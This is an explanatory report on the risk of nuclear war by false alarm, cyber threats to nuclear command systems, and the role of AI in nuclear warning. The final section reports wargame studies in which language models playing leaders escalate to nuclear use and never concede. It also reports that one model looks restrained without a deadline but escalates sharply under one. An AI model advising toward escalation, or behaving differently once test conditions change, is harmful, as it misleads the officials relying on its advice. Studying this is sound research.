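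Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a country with nuclear weapons. In the first scenario, a neighbour of equal strength had stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and declared that it now ruled the region. In the second, more severe scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first. The teams chose from a list of 16 actions and wrote a plan for each scenario.

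The researchers randomly assigned each team a cyber weapon against the enemy's NC3, a weakness to such a weapon in its own NC3, both, or neither. In each case, the researchers told the team that the attack would probably succeed and would stop the victim from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown period.

| Team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the cyber weapon, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
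|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Cyber weapon and weakness | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | Not given one | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Not given one | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, teams that had only the weakness were the least likely to put their nuclear forces on alert and never used them. Many of their players said the weakness made them more restrained. Some doubted their weapons would work, and one team wanted to avoid nuclear war because the enemy could reach its command system. These results are evidence against the simple claim that a government will use its weapons when it fears losing them, and they support Kroenig and Massa on that point.

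Having the cyber weapon was more dangerous. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned to attack the enemy's nuclear forces or command, and 39 of them included a cyber attack on its NC3. Nineteen combined the cyber attack with other methods, such as air strikes. Players trusted the weapon even though the instructions described its effects as uncertain. Just over 30 percent of the teams that had not received the weapon planned to use it anyway.

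The weakness also did harm by leading some teams to pre-delegate the authority to launch or to plan automatic retaliation. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Under that order, a computer intrusion that killed nobody could have started a nuclear war. The evidence comes mainly from the teams' written plans, so it shows that these policies appealed to some players but not how often a real government would adopt them.

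The wargame has several limits:

- About ten teams at most used nuclear weapons, so the difference between 21 and 11 percent could easily be chance.
- There was no live opponent. The game could not show whether two governments with different information would misjudge each other, which is the centre of Gartzke and Lindsay's argument.
- Teams with a weakness knew about it. Their restraint therefore says little about a victim that has detected nothing.
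- The researchers deliberately made the cyber weapon stronger than any that was likely to exist.
- Only about 16 percent of the players had nuclear expertise, and none would have to live with the result.

Schneider and colleagues recommend building NC3 with fewer central hubs and more alternative routes, so that an attacker could not be confident of disabling it. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* supports this, arguing that highly centralised networks can invite deliberate nuclear escalation. But it also finds that complex and entangled networks make inadvertent escalation more likely, so extra routes could add to that risk. Governments could instead agree to stay out of each other's NC3. Satellites once let them check agreements about silos, but no comparable method can show that a network contains no intruder.

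## How likely is nuclear war by false alarm, and why has none happened?

Nobody can put a reliable figure on the risk. One team's estimates range from about 0.001 percent to 7 percent a year, depending on the assumptions. No false alarm has started a nuclear war since August 1949, when the Soviet Union became the second country with the bomb, but that record rules out only a fairly high average risk. Analysts offer three explanations for it: checks and trained people may have stopped the alarms from leading to war, the alarms may have come when nobody expected an attack, or the world may have been lucky.

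### What 77 clean years can show

Suppose the risk of such a war is the same every year. If it is *u*, the chance of getting through 77 years without one is (1 − *u*)^77. At 95 percent confidence, the highest risk that fits the record is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

*u* = 1 − 0.05^(1/77) = 0.038

A yearly risk of almost 4 percent is therefore still possible.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 77 years without a war |
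|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 2% | 21% |
| 3.8% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.03% |

Researchers can't use the historical record to distinguish an annual risk of war of 0.1 percent from one of 1 percent. Over the next century, the chance of war would be about 10 percent at the lower rate and about 63 percent at the higher rate.

The assumption of constant risk is doubtful. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, argues that the yearly risk varied greatly and peaked during the Cuban missile crisis (Hellman, in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*). If so, 3.8 percent is a limit on the average, and the risk in any one year could be well above or below it.

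The limit also depends on the starting date. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, counted only from 1975, by which time they assumed present warning systems and launch procedures were in place. Their 37-year count gave a limit of 8 percent. Extending the count to 2026 lowers the limit to 5.7 percent.

Other estimates fall inside these limits. *What Are the Odds?* (Lundgren, 2018) used Bayes' rule and other statistical methods to put the probability of nuclear war over 66 years at more than 50 percent, equivalent to a constant risk of at least 1 percent a year. Hellman's own figure is also on the order of 1 percent a year. Both estimates cover every route to nuclear war, including deliberate escalation, so they imply a lower risk from false alarms alone.

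### Would an alarm outlast the time to decide?

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) examined whether officers in a single crisis could identify a false alarm before leaders had to decide. They found that leaders would have almost no time to decide unless they adopted launch on warning, and saw evidence that both superpowers expected to be forced to adopt it in a serious crisis. Using NORAD's figures, they concluded that a false alarm serious enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises.

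The calculation assumes that alarms arrive at random, at a steady average rate, and that most are resolved quickly while a few take much longer. If the average resolution time is *y* minutes, the share of alarms that take longer than *w* minutes to resolve is e^(−*w*/*y*). Multiplying that share by the number of alarms in a crisis gives the expected number still unresolved when time runs out.

The table shows how this works with illustrative inputs: a 30-day crisis, an average of 3.5 minutes to resolve an alarm, and 255 alarms a year, the number of possible-threat conferences NORAD held in 1983. At that rate, about 21 alarms would occur during the crisis.

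| Time to decide | Share of alarms still unresolved | Chance of at least one in the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 24% | 99% |
| 12 minutes | 3.2% | 49% |
| 20 minutes | 0.3% | 7% |

A difference of a few minutes changes the estimated risk of nuclear war from near certain to small. The assumption about rare, long alarms can change it as much. Barrett and colleagues say this assumption rests mainly on mathematical reasoning and should be checked against data.

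An unresolved alarm also need not lead to war. The alarm of 3 June 1980 lasted longer than an ICBM's flight, but nobody was close to launching. Wallace and colleagues estimated how often leaders would come under great pressure to fire, but not how often a crisis would occur.

*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a naval officer's thesis, criticised an earlier version of this work by Sennott and Crissey for counting every possible-threat conference as a false alarm and assuming that an alarm unresolved in time would automatically lead to retaliation. The number of these conferences rose from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983, but Marsh attributed the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new rules for calling conferences.

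Marsh counted only threat assessment conferences, the more serious kind. NORAD reported six between 1978 and 1980, which she rounded to one false alarm a year. She then compared two launch rules in peacetime.

- If a president may launch on one type of sensor, the expected wait for an accidental war is at least one year. It would be that short only if the president launched on every such alarm.
- If two types of sensor must agree, a second false alarm has to begin within 27 minutes of the first, so that they overlap for at least 3 minutes of a 30-minute missile flight. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the chance is 27 ÷ 525,600, or about 1 in 19,000. At one alarm a year, the expected wait is more than 19,000 years.

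Marsh concluded that the United States would probably never launch by accident under the two-sensor rule. That conclusion depends on the sensors failing independently. If one alarm in a thousand came from a fault that produced matching reports from both sensors, the wait for an accidental launch would fall to about 950 years, and at one in a hundred it would fall to about 100 years. Failures in NORAD's computers had already shown that shared faults were possible.

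### A fault tree for two countries

Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate the whole risk, including the chance of a crisis and the chance that a leader would launch. They used a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a disaster and works back through the failures that could cause it. The method adds the rates of failures when any one of them is enough, and multiplies probabilities when several must happen together. Engineers use such methods for nuclear power stations and spacecraft, but Hellman warns in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that applying them to deterrence is much harder and needs more research.

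In the model's main branch, a false alarm reaches a threat assessment conference, officers take it to the president, and the president orders a launch. Another branch covers less serious alarms that officers fail to resolve in time during a crisis. A third covers a terrorist nuclear attack that looks like an attack by the other country. Barrett and colleagues assumed that Russian procedures were roughly equivalent to American ones. They ran the model 10,000 times, drawing the inputs from ranges each time.

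| Input | Range or average | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Serious alarms in each country | 0 or 2 a year | NORAD's figures for 1977–83 |
| Yearly chance of a US–Russian crisis | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% | Cuba as the one clear case in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuba |
| Time to decide on an apparent SLBM attack | From almost none to 5.5 minutes | Wallace and colleagues |
| Chance that a leader launches on a false alarm in calm times | 1 in 3 on average | The Norwegian rocket of 1995, counted as one case without a launch |
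| The same chance in a crisis | 1 in 2 on average | No cases |

The average result was a 2 percent chance of war a year, and the median was 0.9 percent. The middle 90 percent of results ran from 0.02 to 7 percent. When Barrett and colleagues assumed that leaders would never launch in calm times, the average fell to 1 percent and the median to 0.3 percent. Half of the average risk therefore came from times when the two countries were not in a crisis.

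Almost no evidence supports the figures for leaders' behaviour. Barrett and colleagues began by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* cases in which an event could have happened but did not, its average probability is then 1 ÷ (*n* + 2), which is one-half with no cases and one-third with one.

A rough hand calculation comes close to the model's result for calm times. The two countries together would have about 1.7 serious alarms a year, or 63 in 37 years. If none of those reached a leader, the method gives each new alarm about a 1 in 65 chance of doing so. Multiplying 1.7 by 1/65, and then by the assumed one-in-three chance of a launch, gives a risk of 0.9 percent a year. This result depends mostly on the length of the record and the assumed chance of a launch. The number of past alarms hardly affects it, because twice as many would have made each one look about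 half as dangerous. If leaders would launch on only one false alarm in a hundred, the calm-time risk would fall to about 0.03 percent a year.

Podvig doubts that Yeltsin used his command case during the 1995 alarm. If Podvig is right, this famous near miss was less serious than believed, but correcting the record would raise the estimated risk. It would remove the only case of a leader rejecting a false alarm, and the assumed chance of a launch in calm times would rise from one-third to one-half.

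Barrett and colleagues put more weight on ranges and trends than on particular values. Some of the model's inputs were probably too high, but it also left out many possible failures. The model is more useful for comparing remedies, because the guess about leaders affects the risk both before and after a change. In the model, the median risk fell from 0.9 to 0.3 percent if both countries moved their missile submarines far from the other's coast, and to 0.5 percent if only one did. It also fell to 0.5 percent if both countries took their forces off alert half of the time without letting the other see when.

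Governments may have better figures in secret on the risk of nuclear war by false alarm, but RAND found in 2016 that the United States did not appear to use any method consistently to assess it.

### What would have had to go wrong next?

Since the models can't measure how close the known alarms came to war, we can instead examine which further failures a launch would have required in each case.

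| Alarm | What stopped it | What would have had to go wrong next |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin airfield, October 1962 | A telephone call and an officer on the runway | Fighters take off and mistake another aircraft for a Soviet bomber |
| Mt. Hebo radar, October 1979 | No second radar confirmed the track | Senior officers believe one radar, and the president launches over one missile |
| Simulated attack, November 1979 | The satellites and radars showed nothing | Officers ignore the sensors, and the president launches |
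| Faulty circuit, June 1980 | The sensors showed nothing, and the numbers made no sense | The same |
| Soviet satellites, September 1983 | Petrov reported a false alarm | Three higher command centres accept the report, and leaders launch without waiting for explosions |
| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | The rocket flew away from Russia | Leaders treat one missile as a full attack and launch without waiting for explosions |

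Every missile alarm in the table was at least two serious mistakes away from a launch, which supports the sceptics. The French analyst Bruno Tertrais reviewed the reported close calls in 2017 and credited prudence and effective safeguards rather than luck. According to an article on the defence website Warrior Maven, claims that the NORAD alarms nearly caused a war are "greatly exaggerated", because no missile attack conference had ever met. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, suggests there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis.

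For the same reason, though, the record contains no test of the last safeguard, an American president's own decision.

A spiral of alerts like the one Bracken described could bypass several checks at once. If a false alarm started the spiral, the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation warns, the other side's preparations would seem to confirm the alarm. Those preparations would be real, so good sensors would not expose the mistake. No published evidence shows that Soviet forces responded to the American precautions of 1979 and 1980.

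### Reliable organisations or normal accidents?

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan tested two theories of accidents against the history of American nuclear weapons. According to high-reliability theory, organisations can run dangerous technology safely if their leaders put safety first, build in backups, train people constantly and learn from mistakes. Normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed in the early 1980s, holds that small faults in a complex system combine in ways that nobody foresaw. If the system is also tightly coupled, meaning that each step quickly triggers the next, people have no time to intervene. Perrow called serious accidents in such systems "normal" because he expected them to happen sooner or later. The evidence fitted Perrow's theory better than Sagan had expected.

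Several false alarms came from equipment meant to make the system safer, such as NORAD's test software in 1979, its line-check messages in 1980 and the sabotage alarm that nearly caused the Wisconsin fighters to take off. As normal accident theory predicts, each of these safeguards also gave the system a new way to fail.

The same theory explains less well why the false alarms did not lead to a launch. Several separate groups of people stood between a false display and a launch, and they had time to check with each other, so that part of the system was loosely coupled. Launch on warning tightens the coupling, and missiles fired from nearby submarines tighten it further.

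Whether NORAD learned from its false alarms should distinguish the theories, but the evidence is mixed. NORAD's repairs after November 1979 did not prevent the alarms of the following June, and its first software check failed within three days. After further repairs, NORAD recorded no threat assessment conferences from 1981 to 1983, even though possible-threat conferences kept increasing. This looks like learning, but some of the improvement may be a change in what NORAD counted. Marsh notes that NORAD's commander had also changed procedure and would probably no longer call a threat assessment conference if the sensor site did not confirm the threat.

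### Alarms in calm times

By Bayes' rule, leaders should doubt an alarm when they have little other reason to expect an attack. Most of the known alarms came at such times, partly because crises are rare. Barrett and colleagues' most likely figure is one crisis in 50 years, lasting about three weeks, which means the two countries spend only about 0.1 percent of the time in one. At 1.7 serious alarms a year, any given crisis would have a 10 percent chance of including one. A single crisis would therefore probably pass without a war even if leaders launched on every serious alarm during it. The absence of a nuclear war by false alarm so far thus provides very little evidence about how leaders would respond to an alarm in a crisis.

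American warning rules could make a crisis more dangerous in another way. Barrett and colleagues quote Blair's account that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence. If any two indicated an attack, NORAD had high confidence that one was under way. In a severe crisis the intelligence would already be alarming, so a single false sensor report could be enough to produce that confidence. NORAD would also have treated the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack. Marsh's figure of 19,000 years depends on the two-sensor rule, which might not have applied in such a crisis.

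This would have made a satellite error like the Soviet one of 1983 much more dangerous on the American side. It would have mattered less for the NORAD computer faults, because no sensor had reported anything.

Low international tension can't explain every case, though. The Moorestown and Wisconsin false alarms came during the Cuban Missile Crisis, when people had good reason to expect an attack, and neither led to one.

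### How much was luck?

In this dispute, luck means that the outcome depended on something nobody had planned or controlled. Chatham House, a British research institute, concluded from declassified documents and interviews that the world had been lucky, and that individuals had "saved the day" several times, often by disobeying protocol.

Luck affected how far some alarms went. The number of launches falsely reported in 1983 depended on the weather, and the Mt. Hebo alarm went no further because one officer broke the rules. But a launch would have required further mistakes by more senior people, so luck explains why these alarms stopped early better than it explains why there was no war. The Wisconsin fighters are stronger evidence that luck helped prevent war, because few safeguards remained once the planes had started to move.

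The two sides also interpret the same behaviour differently. When an officer correctly rejects a computer's report, one side can treat this as evidence of good training. If the officer's instructions were to pass the report on, the other side can treat it as evidence that the procedure failed and a person made up for it.

Counting near misses doesn't settle how likely war by false alarm is, because the result depends on which events count as tests. By the same method as for the 77 years, six serious alarms without a launch still allow a chance of war of up to 39 percent per alarm. Counting all 999 possible-threat conferences that NORAD held between 1977 and 1983 lowers that limit to 0.3 percent, but an alarm that officers dismiss in a minute hardly tests whether a president would launch.

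In *The unbearable lightness of luck*, Pelopidas (2017) examines what happens when officials ignore the role of luck, and argues that overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons is dangerous. He found particularly acute sources of this overconfidence in France, using previously unpublished material on how the French experienced and interpreted the Cuban missile crisis. He also disputes the common assumption that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into caution. A government that wrongly credits its safeguards with preventing war may take greater risks in the next crisis. This is a good reason to study luck, but it does not show how much luck contributed to the absence of nuclear war.

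### Which cases are missing?

The known false alarms are not a representative sample. Bennett points out, in a Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory book on the likelihood of deterrence failure, that secrecy keeps the list of close calls incomplete, so it gives only a lower limit on their number. Those involved may also hide mistakes to avoid blame. Official counts disagree too. NORAD listed two threat assessment conferences for 1978, but Odom had already reported a third in June of that year. NORAD has published no figures on false alarms since the mid-1980s, so Barrett and colleagues had to use data that was already 30 years old.

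Secrecy does not affect the limit of almost 4 percent, because nobody could have hidden a nuclear war. It does affect the models, but hidden alarms would not necessarily mean a higher risk of war. If hundreds of secret alarms ended harmlessly, alarms were more common than the models assume, but each was less likely to lead to war. Hidden cases would be more worrying if some had gone further than the known ones, for example by reaching a leader who seriously considered launching.

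Other biases make the known cases look worse than they were. Writers choose dramatic incidents and add details when retelling them, while ignoring the thousands of false alarms that were routinely rejected. Participants may exaggerate too, as Yeltsin probably did in 1995.

Every case available for study also ended without a war. Researchers can't compare the alarms that people stopped with one that led to war, so any feature the known cases share may look like an effective safeguard. Bennett recommends comparing crises in which leaders came close to using nuclear weapons with crises in which they hardly considered it. For false alarms, the most useful evidence would be NORAD's records since 1983 of how long each alarm lasted and how far up the chain of command it went, and the Russian equivalents.

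## What does this history suggest about artificial intelligence?

Past false alarms suggest that artificial intelligence (AI) could make nuclear warning more accurate and give leaders more time to think. They also suggest that the main danger lies in the reports and options AI gives people, since several people would still have to act on a machine's mistake before it led to a launch. The two kinds of AI that matter most here are machine-learning programs, which find patterns in examples instead of following rules an engineer wrote, and large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from enormous amounts of text and write answers to questions. No published account describes a nuclear alarm that either kind caused, so the evidence comes from older systems, conventional war and experiments.

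### Where AI stands in late 2026

The Pentagon is adopting AI more slowly in nuclear operations than elsewhere. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) said in June that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Some nuclear projects continued, such as using AI to defend NC3 against hackers. This partly matches a prediction in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) that cautious government bureaucracies were unlikely to lead in adopting machine learning, especially for nuclear weapons.

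Other descriptions sound more alarming. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) warns that AI already supports intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decisions in ways that could affect nuclear choices. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to add AI to nuclear command and control.

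Much of the difference depends on what counts as a nuclear system. The warning and launch network itself may contain little AI, but a president in a nuclear crisis would also depend on intelligence agencies, which already use AI in conventional wars.

The public evidence on AI in early warning is mostly of plans and research. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes American early-warning systems as semi-automated, with people still interpreting the sensor data. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and point out connections analysts might miss. Chinese researchers have published work on similar methods, and reports of AI in Russia's Perimeter system remain unconfirmed.

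In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A president who read an assessment written by AI and then ordered a launch would still have kept human control. The agreement is therefore narrower than a promise to keep AI out of launch decisions, which is how Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) describes it. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have now made some promise to keep human control.

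The promise of human control rules out an automatic launch like the one Schwartz and Horowitz described to their survey respondents. It would have changed nothing in the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, because people were already making the decisions. The Arms Control Association points out that governments have not agreed on what human control means or how to enforce it. It proposes technical talks on automatic "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation.

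Such an agreement would be difficult to check. Software in a command centre is as hard to observe as the warning settings that Schelling thought no inspector could verify, and its owner can replace it the day after an inspection.

### Better warning, with almost no attacks to learn from

Some known false alarms were classification errors. An American radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile, and Soviet satellites mistook sunlight for burning missile motors. Machine learning suits such problems when it has many examples. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Agahi adds that a program could compare an infrared signal with those of earlier launches. American warning systems already made that comparison in 1980, so AI would improve an existing step.

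A program could also look for unusual readings that suggest a broken sensor. This might have helped in other cases, but not in June 1980, when the sensors were working and a circuit filled outgoing messages with false numbers. A simple rule comparing those messages with the sensor data would have exposed the error without AI.

The alarms of March 1980 and January 1995 were caused by real rockets, so better classification would not have settled them either. The officers needed to know why somebody had launched the rockets. As Agahi notes, judging that requires political and military context that an AI system may lack.

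AI could still bring large gains. The hypothetical warning system described earlier detected 99 percent of attacks and had a 0.1 percent daily chance of a false alarm. If AI cut that chance to 0.01 percent without missing more attacks, false alarms would be one-tenth as frequent.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one false alarm in a year | 31% | 3.6% |
| Chance that an alarm is real, if the prior is 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1% |
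| Chance that an alarm is real, if the prior is 1 in 100 | 91% | 99% |

False alarms would be far rarer, but leaders would have more reason to believe each one. In a severe crisis, a single alarm would now justify launching even if a mistaken war were almost 99 times as bad as losing the land-based missiles. This is reasonable if the 0.01 percent figure still holds in a crisis. If it does not, the system will be least reliable during a severe crisis, which is also when leaders are most likely to trust it.

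Nobody can check that figure in advance. Ten years without a false alarm would show, at 95 percent confidence, only that the chance of one on an ordinary day was below about 0.08 percent. In a crisis, forces disperse, exercises stop or multiply, and an enemy may jam radars, so the data would be unlike any from those ten years. Chatham House calls this difference between peacetime and crisis data one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions.

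The detection rate is even harder to establish. Missile tests provide real launches to learn from, but no country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another, so developers have to simulate the attack the system is meant to detect. Engineers of older systems had the same problem, but they could specify what a missile should look like. A machine-learning program depends more heavily on its examples, and it may learn an accidental feature of the simulations.

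An AI system that interpreted both the satellite and radar data could also weaken dual phenomenology, since one mistake could produce two matching reports. Officers can reduce this risk by treating the system's output as a third source alongside the original sensor reports.

### Does decision support save time?

Faster analysis would help most if it let officers reject a false alarm sooner. Horowitz and colleagues thought that automation, used properly, could give leaders more time in a crisis, process information faster and carry orders more reliably. They pointed out that it had already made airliners and nuclear power stations safer. The SAGE air defence computers of the 1950s are a closer precedent, since they saved officers time in interpreting radar data.

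In the earlier model of unresolved alarms, there was a 49 percent chance that at least one alarm in a crisis would take longer to resolve than the 12 minutes available for a decision. If AI reduced the average time to resolve an alarm from 3.5 minutes to 2, that chance would fall to about 5 percent.

But this gain would disappear if leaders also had less time. With an average of 2 minutes and only 7 minutes to decide, the chance would be 47 percent, almost the same as before. The Arms Control Association expects AI to shorten decisions in this way, because armies will use the speed to act sooner. The same software gives a government more time to think only if the government keeps its old deadline.

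In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that present AI systems could contribute to a nuclear war by overwhelming leaders with reports and worsening familiar weaknesses of judgement. One such weakness is "psychic numbing", in which people's feelings fail to keep pace with the number of victims.

They describe an experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults read about a winnable ground war with Iran. In the scenario, a nuclear strike on a major city would end the war sooner, with no further deaths among American troops. Of those told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 percent preferred it to continuing the ground war, compared with 27.6 percent of those told it would kill 2 million. When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1 percent, but total support for using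 a nuclear weapon rose to 40 percent because the smaller strike now looked moderate.

All the information in the experiment was accurate, so better information alone would not have removed the problem. This supports the Arms Control Association's worry about leaders choosing from menus of options written by an algorithm. However, the experiment did not involve AI, and a menu written by staff officers could have had the same effect. The participants were members of the public, who had no advisers and no responsibility for the result.

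If the way a program presents options can make a strike look moderate, it can also make the strike's harm harder to ignore. An AI system could keep updating the kind of crisis display that Davis proposed in 1989 and always include the option of waiting, but somebody would have to decide beforehand that this was its purpose.

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement, could undo many of these benefits. The history offers little support for the fear of Horowitz and colleagues that operators might show this bias in a crisis. The bomber crews of June 1980 were following instructions more than trusting a display, and Petrov rejected his computer's report in 1983 partly because he knew the system was unreliable.

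A reliable AI system would remove that reason for doubt. An officer who had seen it make one mistake in ten years would have little practice in overruling it and would struggle to explain why a particular alarm was different. Training with deliberate errors could help, as long as the errors never reach a live display. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* takes a similar view of the danger, arguing that AI will not start a nuclear war anytime soon.

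### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, a false intelligence report nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. CNN revealed this on 18 September. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarises how the error spread:

1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest.
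2. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated within the military.
4. Forces prepared to intercept the ship. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board.
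5. Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and stopped the operation.

CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. Its account relies on four anonymous sources, only two of whom described the preparations to board. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

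One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, treats the episode as one that could have led to human extinction. For that to happen, China would have had to answer the boarding with force, and both governments would have had to keep escalating until one used nuclear weapons. None of these accounts mentions a nuclear alert on either side. The episode is better evidence about how an AI error can move through a military organisation than about how close the two countries came to war.

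A chatbot's mistake appeared in the format of an ordinary intelligence report, so it looked like something analysts had written and checked. Format had also misled people in earlier cases, such as NORAD's line-check messages in 1980 and the KGB's unsourced reports for RYaN.

Officials caught the error by going back to the evidence behind the report, as officers in 1979 and 1980 went back to the sensors. But those officers had the sensor displays in front of them and doubted the alarms within minutes. Checking an intelligence report means finding the original documents and someone who can interpret them, and in this case aircraft had already taken off. CNN found that the American military and intelligence agencies had no single standard for verifying information produced by AI.

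One bad report cannot show whether AI makes intelligence less accurate. Analysts make mistakes without it, and nobody has published how many errors AI has prevented. A program that compared the draft report with its sources might have caught this error. The case does show that human oversight was not enough to stop the error early, since a person asked the question, approved the answer and sent it on.

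### Finding mobile missiles

AI could threaten second-strike capability by making hidden weapons easier to find. Horowitz and colleagues expected machine learning to help countries locate and track mobile missiles and submarines by sorting through large amounts of data. They added that a disarming strike would need this information in real time, which limits what the software can achieve.

Another limit is that even accurate software makes many errors when it searches a large number of vehicles. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has 50 mobile launchers among 100,000 lorries, and that software recognises 99 percent of the launchers and mistakes 0.1 percent of the lorries for launchers. It would report about 50 real launchers and 100 false ones, so an attacker would have to strike 150 targets or check them all first. There would still be a 39 percent chance that the software had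 missed at least one launcher. Decoys would make the search harder.

As with accurate missiles, a country's fear of a disarming first strike may matter more than the attacker's real chance of success. A World Economic Forum article (2018) warned that a system able to see everything might convince a country that it was open to such a strike. The country would then look for a way to restore the balance. Horowitz and colleagues argue that the states most afraid of losing their ability to retaliate will be the most willing to accept risky automation. AI surveillance by one country could therefore push another towards an automatic launch system, even if the surveillance worked badly.

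Accurate surveillance can also make a crisis worse. Slovic and Lin imagine an exercise in which AI correctly detects mobile launchers on the move, and a worried official suspects that they are preparing for something. But launchers also leave their bases to avoid being destroyed. If AI reports every such precaution within minutes, the spiral of alerts that Bracken described could speed up.

The same tools could calm a mistaken fear, as satellite photographs did in 1961 when they disproved the missile gap. A program that monitored thousands of sites could show leaders that most launchers were still in their garages, which would be valuable evidence if a single radar indicated an attack. But it would have to report the absence of preparations as carefully as their presence, which KGB officers often failed to do for RYaN.

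### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models behave when they play national leaders. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each game involved two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

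| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | Never |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | Twice, through simulated accidents |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | Once, by choice |

The win columns exclude games in which a model played itself. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other reduced its level of force only a quarter of the time.

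GPT-5.2 changed the most when it faced a deadline. It was restrained in open-ended games and lost them all, but it escalated sharply when a fixed final turn made defeat certain. An AI adviser that looks cautious in tests without a deadline may therefore give different advice when time is short.

Much of the high rate of nuclear use was due to the game's rules. Territory moved towards whichever side escalated further, and a large enough lead won the game, so a model could gain ground by using a nuclear weapon and would usually lose if it conceded. The instructions also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and tolerant of risk.

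In the simulations, a nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming more extreme, and the opponent could not tell that the escalation was unintended. A critique on the website LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that these accidents could only escalate the conflict. In a real crisis, an order might also fail to arrive, or a missile might fail to launch.

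Jensen and colleagues instead used 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, written by international relations experts. Eight models, again including GPT-5.2, answered each version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose among doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers about escalation. Nuclear threats made up 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

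GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 64 percent of its games in one study and in under 2 percent of its answers in the other. Part of the gap arises because a game offers many chances to use them. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2 percent chance on each turn would lead to nuclear use in about 28 percent of games. The rest probably comes from the opponents, deadlines and scoring. The models' willingness to use nuclear weapons therefore depends on the setting, so researchers cannot measure it once and apply the result elsewhere.

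Even repeating the same question could change the answer. All five responses matched for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some responses and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not see this variation. Jensen and colleagues recommend asking repeatedly and changing the order of the options, which is a sensible minimum for any government that consults such a system.

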